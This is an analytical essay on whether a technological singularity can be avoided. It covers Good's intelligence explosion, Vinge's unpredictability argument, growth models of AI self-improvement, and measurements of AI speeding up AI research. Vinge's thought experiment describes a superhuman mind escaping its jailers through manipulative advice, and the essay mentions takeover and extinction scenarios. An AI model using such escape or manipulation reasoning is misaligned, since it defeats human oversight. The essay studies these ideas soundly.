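# Whether a technological singularity can be avoided, and whether AI could transform society without superintelligence

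## What is the Singularity, and what would it mean to avoid it?

The technological singularity, or the Singularity, is a hypothetical event in which technology creates minds more intelligent than human ones. After that, existing models of the future would no longer apply, and change would be too fast and too deep for people to foresee or steer. This form of the idea comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

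Vinge also asked whether anyone could avoid the Singularity. He answered that if it can happen, it will, because competition would drive people toward it. He also thought that without superhuman minds there would be no such break, only a surplus of technology that society never properly absorbed. People have disputed both claims ever since, and the two disputes are easy to confuse.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

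Mathematicians use the word "singularity" for a point at which a function breaks down, as 1/x does when x reaches zero. Its use for human history goes back to *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of one of the founders of modern computing. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, his friend, about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark takes up one sentence, directly after von Neumann's worry that people might one day stop valuing abstract science. It does not mention thinking machines, and Ulam does not make clear which of the two men chose the word.

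In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), von Neumann worried that accelerating technology was running out of room on the earth. He argued that faster machines had widened the area human undertakings cover more than they had shortened the time those undertakings take, because human reaction times and habits fix most time scales. With nuclear weapons, and perhaps soon control of the climate, the effects had grown as large as the globe, leaving no room to expand. His argument is about geography and politics, but it assumes that human beings set the pace, which would no longer hold if a machine could think faster than people.

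In a lecture at IBM, the British statistician I. J. Good (1959) supposed that engineers had built a machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, that could design a better one. An "explosion" would follow. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, nobody would need to work, and the outcome might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race. Good guessed that developing a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which means it would arrive between 1972 and 1989.

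Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, made the argument in the form people still repeat. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought that someone would more likely than not build one within the twentieth century. He had no wish to avoid this, and wrote in his opening sentence that human survival depends on building one early.

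The argument is incomplete because an intelligence explosion depends on how much better each new machine is and how much harder the next improvement becomes. Knowing that a machine can design a better one does not settle either question.

Vinge used von Neumann's word, "singularity", for the runaway that Good had described, though he noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. He saw four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network, together with its users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity. People might become so closely linked with computers that they would count as superhuman themselves. Finally, biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly. The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, and he based his forecast on how steadily hardware had been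 improving. An acquaintance had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years, so he gave specific dates. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a window with about four years left.

Later debate has focused almost entirely on computers, but the other routes also matter for avoiding a singularity. Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and thought it very likely an easier way to superhumanity than pure AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in human beings. He thought the Internet might get there first of all the projects he listed. If he was right, a ban on AI research alone would leave major routes to a singularity open.

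### One word, three claims

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, complained that people had confused several ideas by calling them all "the singularity". He sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much stronger one (Yudkowsky, 2007).

The accelerating change school, whose best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, starts from the observation that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that technological change follows curves smooth enough to predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. Vinge's school, the event horizon, holds that minds improved beyond the human level will make the future different in kind from the present. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be at least as smart as a superhuman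 mind to know what it would do. Advocates of the third school, the intelligence explosion, include Good and Yudkowsky himself. They argue that because intelligence produces technology, technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction gone critical, and intelligence rises far past the human level before it meets physical limits.

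Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone might predict the year 2099 by extending Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts both the event horizon claim that the future after that point is unpredictable and the intelligence explosion claim that progress would no longer follow its earlier pace.

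The claims can also fail separately. General acceleration could tail off while a single laboratory still built a superhuman mind. Steady human research could produce superhuman minds without a self-improvement loop. Or a loop could start but level off after a few rounds, with machines only slightly better than people. Researchers hold mixed positions. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, gives the example of Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but expects a "slow takeoff", a gradual approach to superintelligence that becomes very fast only later. Yudkowsky now thinks that ordinary improvements to AI by human researchers may produce big enough leaps before any self-improvement begins.

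According to AISafety.info, AI alignment researchers no longer use the word "singularity" much, partly because of this confusion. Company heads still do. In July 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "we are now in the singularity", and described a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. This is a claim about accelerating change, and one can accept it and still deny that the Singularity in Vinge's sense has happened.

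### Superintelligence, human-level AI and transformative AI

Superintelligence is an intellect, or a system of intellects, that far exceeds the best humans in virtually every cognitive field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar early definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, which included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields and left open how a superintelligence might be built. A program that beats every human at chess does not qualify, because its ability is too narrow. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets a higher bar, reserving the term for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Vinge's condition was looser, since a mind can be greater than human by a small margin. He called a human-equivalent mind running at very high speed "weakly" superhuman, but doubted that speed was the important part, since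 a dog's mind running that fast might not reach a single human insight even after a thousand years of experience. He believed that strong superhumanity, which would be a different kind of mind, was the better guide to what would follow.

Human-level AI can do nearly all the cognitive work that people do, about as well as they do it. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but they disagree about which people it must match. *From AGI to ASI* sets the bar at the median person's performance on most cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of attempts to predict AI progress, lists a definition common in surveys of experts, under which a machine carries out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. It also lists a far stricter one, under which a machine matches or beats the best professionals at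 virtually all cognitive tasks. The choice affects Good's argument. A machine as good as the best engineers has plausibly reached the point where his loop begins, but matching the median person isn't enough to show that a machine has, because the typical person cannot design a computer.

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* connects the idea with Holden Karnofsky, an analyst and grant-maker who proposed as a threshold any process that automates scientific and technological advance, and with later forecasting models that use measurable impact on the whole economy as the criterion instead of a level of ability. Because the definition depends on effects rather than intelligence, cheap and reliable software well below the human level could qualify if enough firms and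 governments reorganised themselves around it, while a superintelligence that its makers never used would not.

### Four meanings of "avoidable"

People who say that the Singularity can be avoided may mean that it will never happen, even if nobody tries to prevent it. Vinge took this possibility seriously. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop put computers ten to forty years away from the raw processing power of the brain, but a minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than biologists generally believed, which could leave the hardware of the day short by a factor of ten billion. In that case, he thought, engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of chip design, hardware performance would level off early in the 2000s, and the Singularity would never happen. The stall would have to be permanent, because one that ended after thirty years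 would only postpone the Singularity.

Prevention means that people choose never to build superhuman minds, though they could, whether because of laws and treaties or because they settle on other designs. Vinge held this to be impossible. Von Neumann had reached much the same conclusion about dangerous technology in general. He argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that in the long run only an end to all technological progress would suppress the harmful ones. Such a ban would need a worldwide authority so perfect that its existence would mean the world's political problems were already solved. The one exception he allowed was that people might accept such a restraint if the disasters they feared had already happened.

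Delaying the singularity is a much more modest goal than preventing it. Von Neumann used military secrecy to illustrate how poorly attempts to separate harmful technology from useful technology work, since the separation lasts perhaps half a decade. That is too short for prevention, but it is a substantial delay if people can use the time. Good expected a very short transition from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He recommended simulating intelligence on ordinary computers because this would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. His approach meant starting the research earlier, which is not what most advocates of delay now have in mind. Vinge objected that a ban merely ensures that someone else gets there first, but this is a weaker objection to delay because it mainly concerns who gets there, not how much later they do.

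Finally, people may still be able to shape the Singularity if it happens. This would avoid only the worse versions of the event, but it is often what people are asking for. Good thought it was important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Vinge argued that nobody can prevent the Singularity, but added that we are its initiators and are free to set its initial conditions. He compared it to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and admitted that the right nudge may not be clear.

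An argument about one of these meanings can be irrelevant to another. Evidence that research is getting harder supports failure and perhaps delay, but it doesn't help anyone shape the outcome. A proof that no treaty can hold for a century would rule out prevention by treaty, but not a ten-year pause.

### Does great change need superintelligence?

The other dispute is about whether AI has to surpass us before it can remake economies and institutions. In 1959, Good came close to saying that it does. He thought a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was near the critical size for an explosion, so nearly all the noticeable change would come after the explosion. That guess now looks wrong, since AI far less capable than an ultraintelligent machine is in daily use. Vinge expected automation to replace higher and higher-level jobs on the way to the Singularity, with true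 technological unemployment finally arriving as one sign that it was near. Large social change could therefore begin before any superhuman mind existed, though he denied that this change would be a real break with the past.

So answering one question does not settle the other. If machines levelled off at about human ability and the Singularity never came, employers could still run millions of copies of them. Whether that transformed society would still depend on costs, law, and how quickly organisations change. A treaty against superintelligence would likewise leave less capable AI legal and spreading. Nor would showing that ordinary AI can transform the economy prove that the Singularity is avoidable. The profits might fund the research that brings it about, or they might satisfy everyone enough that demand for more powerful AI disappears.

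## Does prediction fail once minds surpass ours?

Anyone who wants to prevent the Singularity, or to steer it, needs some idea of what would follow it. Vinge argued that nobody can have one. He did not set his argument out in steps, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. Once technology has created minds greater than human ones, those minds will drive progress.
2. To forecast what progress will bring, we have to be able to model the minds that drive it.
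3. We cannot model minds far greater than ours, just as animals cannot model us.
4. So from that point on, our models of the future fail.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but Vinge's evidence that we cannot model greater minds was thin. He reported that science fiction writers, who try to work out in detail what technology might do, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They could once place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now their extrapolations reached it soon. He also argued from evolution that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running through possibilities in their heads. Machines that ran such simulations faster still would, he argued, be as far ahead of us as we are of animals. Because this comparison is about speed, it gives a reason to expect rapid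 change but does not by itself show that we could not understand the change.

### Fast minds and different minds

Vinge argued that nobody could safely confine a superhuman machine, using the case of a weakly superhuman mind, which differs from a human one only in speed. In his example, you are a prisoner in your own house, and your jailers think a million times more slowly than you do. For each of their days, you have about 2,700 years to come up with helpful advice that would happen to set you free. The jailers could not keep up, but with your notes and enough time they could follow every step of your thinking. They would also know some important things about you in advance, such as that you want to get out.

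The jailers have less time to prepare. Nobody in 700 BC could have forecast the present day, and a civilisation of human-like minds running at that speed could go through as much change overnight. Weak superhumanity therefore makes the near future hard to predict in the same way that the distant future already is.

Vinge imagined that strongly superhuman minds would communicate far faster than speech or writing allows, copy and merge parts of themselves, and enlarge or shrink their self-awareness to suit the problem. Much of what we know about people assumes that each person is one separate and lasting self. Promises, punishment and personal ambition make little sense otherwise. Without that assumption, a forecaster could learn little by asking what a person would do in the same position. Only strong superhumanity supports the conclusion that our models fail altogether, and it is also the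 more speculative idea. Vinge later acknowledged that his account of it relied on analogies with distributed computer systems.

### The 1998 symposium

The economist Robin Hanson organized a symposium, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did so and Vinge replied, after which anyone could join an open email discussion from 6 to 20 September 1998. Vinge noticed that people in earlier conversations had mostly doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one, while these commentators most often attacked his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. The symposium is therefore a useful test of that claim, but not of whether superhuman minds are coming, since few participants doubted that they were.

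Bostrom found three separate claims behind the word "singularity". Verticality is the claim that technological development becomes extremely fast. Superintelligence is the claim that someone creates superhuman AI. Unpredictability is the claim that there is a point beyond which we can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell which belonged to the definition. It was unclear, for example, whether superhuman AI and extremely fast progress would count as a singularity if people could still foresee the results. Bostrom considered this a purely verbal question, but one worth clearing up. The philosopher David Chalmers later left unpredictability out, defining a singularity in *The Singularity* simply as an intelligence explosion that reaches superintelligence.

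Unpredictability is a very strong claim, because it means that we cannot learn anything about the world after the Singularity. Bostrom pointed out that if we believed this, we would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, since we could not foresee how any present action would affect that world. Vinge therefore could not consistently hold the claim while urging people to set good initial conditions, though the claim could still be true. The same ignorance would also weaken the case for prevention, because someone who knew nothing about the aftermath could not say that it would be bad, and their only reason to avoid it would be an attachment to the present.

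Some people accept that forecasts fail and plan anyway. Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, writing about nanotechnology, argued that predictability is irrelevant because preparing for the future does not require accurate prediction. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom says that doing away with prediction is misguided, though he agrees that forecasts of technology are notoriously unreliable. Crow and Sarewitz are right that preparation does not require precise prediction, but a government that stores grain instead of preparing for floods still relies on a rough prediction of which disasters to expect.

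Bostrom also forecast that a superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, he thought economic reasoning would help predict some of their behaviour. And because people will build the first superintelligence, he thought we should be able to learn a lot about what it will do from its makers' values. He imagined a small number of "tracks", each leading to the state of the world that best satisfies the values that prevailed. Even someone who knew the track might be unable to work out what that state would look like. Predicting from the makers' values also depends on them giving the machine the values they intend. Bostrom thought they would fail to do this only if they made a serious mistake, but if they did, knowing their wishes would be of very little help.

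Vinge compared people trying to understand posthumans, the superhuman successors to humanity, with goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson objected that this assumes no creature can understand another that is much more intelligent. He thought the important difference was more like a threshold. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between restricted systems and general ones, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results. Goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought. People can think abstractly, so even if understanding posthumans required new concepts, someone could probably explain those concepts to us. Groups of people already manage systems too complex for any single member. Hanson thought the future was uncertain in the usual way, and he saw no point beyond which it became impossible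 to predict.

His reply answers the claim that superhuman minds would be incomprehensible better than the claim that they would be unpredictable. A general ability to reason means we could eventually follow a good explanation, but a forecaster has to finish before the event. With a pencil and enough paper, for example, you could work through every calculation a chess program makes, but you would finish long after the game was over.

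Hal Finney, a programmer who joined the open discussion, doubted that the analogy was accurate even about animals. Insects probably have no understanding as we know it, but their instincts contain a working model of the world that includes us. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal to avoid, which is often correct. In the same way, we might predict simple aspects of posthuman behaviour without appreciating the thought behind it. This offers limited comfort, because the butterfly's instinct helps it avoid a person with a net but doesn't protect it from pesticides.

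Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he had come to find a more level-headed picture plausible. He thought that self-awareness is probably a very small part of what goes on in a person's mind, and that the same might be true of a superhuman. Its self-aware layer might be no deeper than a human being, with vast processing underneath. It would then resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition. He still found a milder claim very credible, that progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively different from past progress and less knowable.

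Hanson was disappointed with this, and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans. In a post to the list, *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, he argued that the real disagreement was about timing. Most people would accept that such changes are possible over a billion years, while Vinge thought them likely within a few years. Hanson doubted this partly because early work tends to use up the easiest improvements. If the real disagreement is about timing, Vinge's claim could hold with fast human-like minds rather than minds of a different kind, provided they could speed up progress that much.

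### A horizon is not an infinity

Another commentator, Anders Sandberg, had distinguished three versions of the singularity. In the transcension, people change into something completely different and unknowable. At the inflexion point, progress stops accelerating and starts to slow. The prediction horizon is the date after which the world becomes too strange for us to predict or understand much about it. Sandberg considered the transcension the most dangerous version because people tend to treat it as destiny and end the discussion by saying that we cannot predict anything beyond it. The prediction horizon is a more modest idea, since it describes the observer's limits. Vinge agreed that a person who became superhuman would see the event as a horizon, but he preferred the word "singularity" because he thought the change would probably be as great as the difference between a chimpanzee and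 a human.

The argument that prediction fails doesn't require anything to become infinite. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine meanings of the term. He distinguishes the prediction horizon, which he credits to Vinge, from "infinite progress", where the rate of progress becomes infinite in a finite time. Few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible, but the word "singularity" has led some to assume that the whole idea depends on it and is therefore unphysical. Vinge said this suggestion of infinity was probably the name's greatest weakness. He had wanted a word for the point where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, again described what lies beyond that point only as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before".

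In one of the models that Sandberg reviews, superhuman minds could arrive without any acceleration. Human intelligence stays at a constant level X, while machine intelligence starts far below it and grows linearly, Y = a + bt, where t is time. The machines overtake people at t = (X − a)/b. On Vinge's account, prediction begins to fail around then, although machine intelligence is growing no faster than before. The moment would probably surprise people, because we notice differences in intelligence much more easily near our own level than far below it.

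Growth can also be predictable right up to a mathematical singularity. A quantity that follows 1/(T − t) becomes infinite at time T, but anyone who knows the equation can calculate its value at every earlier moment. When a growth model produces an infinite value, the sensible reading is that the model stops applying sometime before T and another process takes over, though that process need not be incomprehensible.

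### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky offers the best repair of Vinge's argument. He coined the term "Vingean uncertainty" for the uncertainty we face when predicting an agent more intelligent than ourselves. Suppose an ordinary chess player faces Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. If he could always predict Deep Blue's next move, he could make the move it would make in his position, and he would play as well as it does. He doesn't play that well, so he cannot always predict its moves. Yet he can be almost certain that Deep Blue will win. Against a stronger program, he would be less able to predict the moves but more certain of the result.

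The standard Elo system in chess predicts a player's expected score from the difference in ratings alone, without any information about how either player thinks. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives about 0.99.

Yudkowsky contrasted a strong chess player with one who moves at random. You could not predict either player's moves, but you would expect the random player to lose. The example undermines the premise that we have to model the minds driving progress before we can forecast anything. Deep Blue's human opponent has no usable model of how it chooses its moves, but he knows its goal, its skill, and the rules of the game.

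For a superhuman mind, we may know none of these things well. If Deep Blue were trying to make a pretty pattern on the board, we could not predict the result from its skill at winning. We also know the rules less well outside chess. Every legal chess move is known beforehand, but in the wider world a more intelligent agent may find options that nobody thought to list.

Vinge had suggested something similar in 1998. He speculated that after the Singularity, people might be able to attain any goal that a human can state and whose success can be measured objectively. He was predicting results without saying how anyone would reach them. Michael Nielsen, a physicist in the symposium, gave exceptions. If Einstein's relativity is right, a superintelligence very likely cannot signal faster than light. Quantum mechanics rules out a machine that copies unknown quantum states. Physicists first noticed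 this in 1982, although the proof uses only facts known since the 1920s. Computer scientists have proved that certain problems have no efficient solution, even on a quantum computer. Vinge accepted that some clear goals are unattainable.

Forecasts of limits like these are the most likely to hold. Forecasts of outcomes hold when we know the goal, or when many different goals would lead to the same behaviour. Bostrom's expanding sphere is an example of the second case, because extra matter and energy would help with almost any ambitious project. But it assumes ambition, which may not come with intelligence. Nielsen remarked that the brilliant physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. We can also forecast that change will be large without knowing what it will be. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* argues that superintelligent beings will have ideas and intentions we cannot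 now conceive, and that this is a reason to expect profound change.

We have no good way to forecast the details of a world with superhuman minds, such as which inventions they would make, in what order, or what jobs and governments would look like afterwards. Nielsen was unsure that anyone could say much about social, political and economic institutions, which are already hard to forecast when people run them. He still thought the future could be predicted, because in his view prediction requires only that we give some outcomes a higher probability than others. For example, nobody was certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in the 1996 American presidential election, but the evidence made it very likely.

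The horizon also begins only when superhuman minds start to drive progress. Until then, people with familiar motives make the decisions. Vinge's argument therefore gives us no special reason to distrust forecasts about whether laboratories will keep competing, whether a treaty would hold, or how less capable AI will affect the economy. He relied on such a forecast when he predicted that competition would make the Singularity unavoidable.

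## When would self-improving AI run away, and when would it level off?

Competition can bring about the Singularity only if it is technically possible, which it may not be. Each machine in Good's loop might be a smaller improvement than the one before. Whether that happens depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find and how much extra research each one enables AI to do.

### The growth equation

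Let A be the capability of AI, measured for example by how much its software gets out of a given amount of computing power. A simple model of self-improvement is

dA/dt = cA^s

The left-hand side is the speed at which capability grows. The constant c sets the speed at the start, and the exponent s determines how much faster growth becomes as A rises. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−s) times as long as the one before. If s is 1, every doubling takes equally long and growth is exponential. If s is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If s is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many of them fit into a finite time.

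Suppose that the first doubling takes six months:

| s | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together | Infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 21 months | 10 years | never completed |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years | never completed |
| 1.2 | 52 days | 2.9 years | 3.9 years |

At s = 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. The total time therefore stays below a fixed limit however many doublings there are, just as the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... never exceeds 1.

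Even at s = 0.8, AI capability has no upper limit. It rises about a thousandfold in ten years and keeps growing after that, though at a declining percentage rate. AI could therefore surpass humans, which is all that Vinge's definition of the Singularity requires, even without a runaway.

The value of s depends on the returns to research and on AI's share of the work. Economists who study innovation often write the speed of progress as R^λ × A^(1−β), where R is research effort and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps at any one time, and it falls below 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. In a July 2026 report that *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites, Phil Trammell of the research institute Epoch AI argues that limits on working in parallel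 could delay a singularity even after AI has taken over the research. Dividing λ by β gives the returns to research, r, the number of doublings of A that each doubling of research effort eventually produces.

If AI does some of the research, making it 1% more capable raises total research effort by a%. The exponent becomes s = 1 − β + λa, which is greater than 1 exactly when a × r is greater than 1. While people do all the research, a is zero, and s stays below 1 as long as new ideas keep getting harder to find. If r is 1.2, the loop runs away when AI does all the research, since a is 1 and a × r is 1.2, but it doesn't run away when a is 0.5, since a × r is then 0.6.

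Physical limits would stop the curve for s = 1.2 before it became infinite. Chips need energy, materials and cooling, and every problem takes some minimum number of steps to solve. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimated that better software could multiply the effective computing power of AI by about ten trillion, or about 43 doublings, before it reached such limits. The curve completes 43 doublings less than four days before the date on which it becomes infinite, so a limit that far away would hardly change its course.

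Delays matter long before the 43rd doubling, which would last about half a day. Training a leading AI model takes about three months, and on this curve the sixth doubling already takes only that long. After that, AI could keep up with the curve only if each training run delivered more than one doubling, or if most improvements came from quicker methods such as fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model.

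### Do ideas get harder too quickly?

In the 1998 symposium on Vinge's idea, Hanson described the picture he thought many believers had in mind. An engineer works on making itself 1% smarter, a task that stays equally hard however smart the engineer becomes. That amounts to s = 2. If the first doubling took six months, the engineer's intelligence would become infinite after one year.

To support his objection that early work uses up the easy improvements, Hanson pointed to schools, which teach the most valuable concepts first, so further schooling eventually adds less to productivity. For decades, computers had made chip engineers much more capable without accelerating Moore's law, because chips had become harder to design. Later research on innovation supports him. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that steady progress in traditional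 industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, has required ever more research effort.

This evidence shows that β is greater than zero, which rules out a runaway while people do the research. It doesn't show what would happen once AI did the research. The engineers who kept Moore's law going had better and better tools, but they still did much of the thinking themselves, and nobody could double the number of good engineers by copying them.

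Yudkowsky had made a similar point in reply to such objections. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treated Good's argument as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more thinking ability an AI gets by using its present ability to improve itself. He illustrated this with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. The reaction's key number, k, is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

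Yudkowsky described an "intelligence fizzle", with k below 1, in which returns grow only with the logarithm of the work invested. An AI that invests 1,000 units of work in itself gains about 6.908 units. If it adds those to its investment, the gain rises to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. In this case, millions of machines as clever as von Neumann would achieve little more than a single one. If k is just above 1, the world economy keeps growing exponentially and AI gradually speeds it up, which Yudkowsky took to be roughly Hanson's view. If k is well above 1, the result is Good's intelligence explosion.

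Yudkowsky used human evolution to argue for an intelligence explosion. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains had not become drastically harder to evolve. He admitted that this was a great oversimplification. The evidence is also indirect, because we can learn little from natural selection among random variations about how much research it takes to improve a neural network. His argument from economic history is more convincing. People have reinvested the gains from agriculture, science and computers in many things, but never in larger or faster brains. An AI could reinvest its gains in the equivalent of a better brain, so its growth may not resemble past economic growth. This is a reason to doubt forecasts that AI progress will level off, but we can't use it to estimate r.

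The Chicago reaction also shows how much delays matter. Its k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, which was slow enough to control. It grew that slowly because it depended on a small fraction of neutrons that appear late. Without them, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k.

### Three loops with different delays

Davidson and his colleagues at the research organisation Forethought distinguish three feedback loops through which AI can improve itself. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods, data and ways of using existing models. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of semiconductor companies, so the same number of factories make better chips. In the chip production loop, robots build and run the factories and mine the raw materials.

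| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone would accelerate | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a model | about 50% | about 13 factors of ten |
| Chip technology | many months to produce a new stock of chips | about 65% | about 6 more |
| Chip production | years to build factories | about 80% | about 5 more on Earth |

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can generate the training data themselves. The software feedback loop could cause the most sudden explosion, but it is also the most likely to be too weak to cause one. Their central estimate of r for software is 1.2, just above the critical value, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. In chip technology, each doubling of all research inputs has historically produced about five doublings of computing power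 per dollar, though they expect fewer from a doubling of thinking alone. In chip production, doubling the number of robots doubles how many new robots they can build, and improvements in robot design would add to that growth.

The loops would also add to one another. Davidson and colleagues give a 75% chance of acceleration once AI runs both software and chip research, and 90% once it runs all three loops. So if the software loop failed to cause a runaway, one might still come later and more slowly, through factories. These odds are judgements made on the assumption that regulation, conflict and other human obstacles do not interfere.

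Estimates of r for software are especially uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues show that, when growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Published estimates of efficiency growth range from 1.5 times a year, for the main stage of training at small scale, to ten times a year for the whole process. If research effort grows threefold a year, those figures give an r of about 0.4 or about 2.1. Estimates of growth in research effort are also uncertain, because AI companies do not publish how much of their computing power AI researchers use.

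### Scarce compute, slow experiments and bottleneck tasks

Even with a high r, progress won't run away if AI can do only part of the research. Suppose half the time needed to develop a new AI system goes into thinking and programming, and half into waiting for experiments. If AI made the thinking and programming instantaneous, development would take half as long, and more gains in capability would not shorten it further. In the model, a falls toward zero, which brings s below 1.

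Experiments are a plausible bottleneck because they need compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the compute OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments. A cleverer researcher may need fewer experiments, or learn more from small ones, so intelligence can partly replace compute, but nobody knows how far. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure this using changes in the relative prices of labour and compute was inconclusive. Shortages of good data, or of human judgement about which ideas are worth trying, could also be bottlenecks.

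A bottleneck can also end a runaway that has already begun. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. For example, if software uses its chips at 50% efficiency, even an AI that is excellent at rewriting it can at most double that efficiency. Once AI has exhausted the gains from the parts of the work it does well, progress depends on the parts it does badly, and the acceleration stops until it learns to do those.

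But more capable AI also earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data and makes runaway growth more likely. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a larger version of their model, where it can raise the total past the threshold even if software research alone falls short. The loop works more slowly than software research and depends on how much the wider economy gains from AI.

### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

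AI companies now do much of their research with AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff first wrote all their code themselves, then copied in short pieces from chatbots, and since 2025 have used agents that write and edit entire files. An OpenAI chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows that the median researcher there spent almost nothing a day on coding agents in February 2026 and about $600 a day in late August.

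In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, a measure of how much of the company's AI research its model Claude does. Claude led 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the index depends partly on Claude's judgement of its own work. The futurist Ramez Naam points out that in Anthropic's graph, AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research tasks but completes none of them autonomously.

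The index measures who does the work, and AI could do a large share of it without making progress much faster. People are also poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran experiments in which software developers worked with and without AI. In early 2025, AI made their tasks take 19% longer. In a later round, developers from the original group were 18% faster with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were 4% faster, again with a range that included no benefit. METR thinks the true gain could be much higher, because some of the developers and tasks likely to benefit most never entered the experiment. In a METR (2026) survey, the median estimates were that AI tripled people's speed but raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times.

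METR then studied the pace of a whole company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on staffing, compute and the test scores of released and unreleased models. They also interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered a range of 1.3 to 3 times possible (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

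The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. From October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. The index also consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other kinds of work. And if progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, part of the acceleration is a return to normal.

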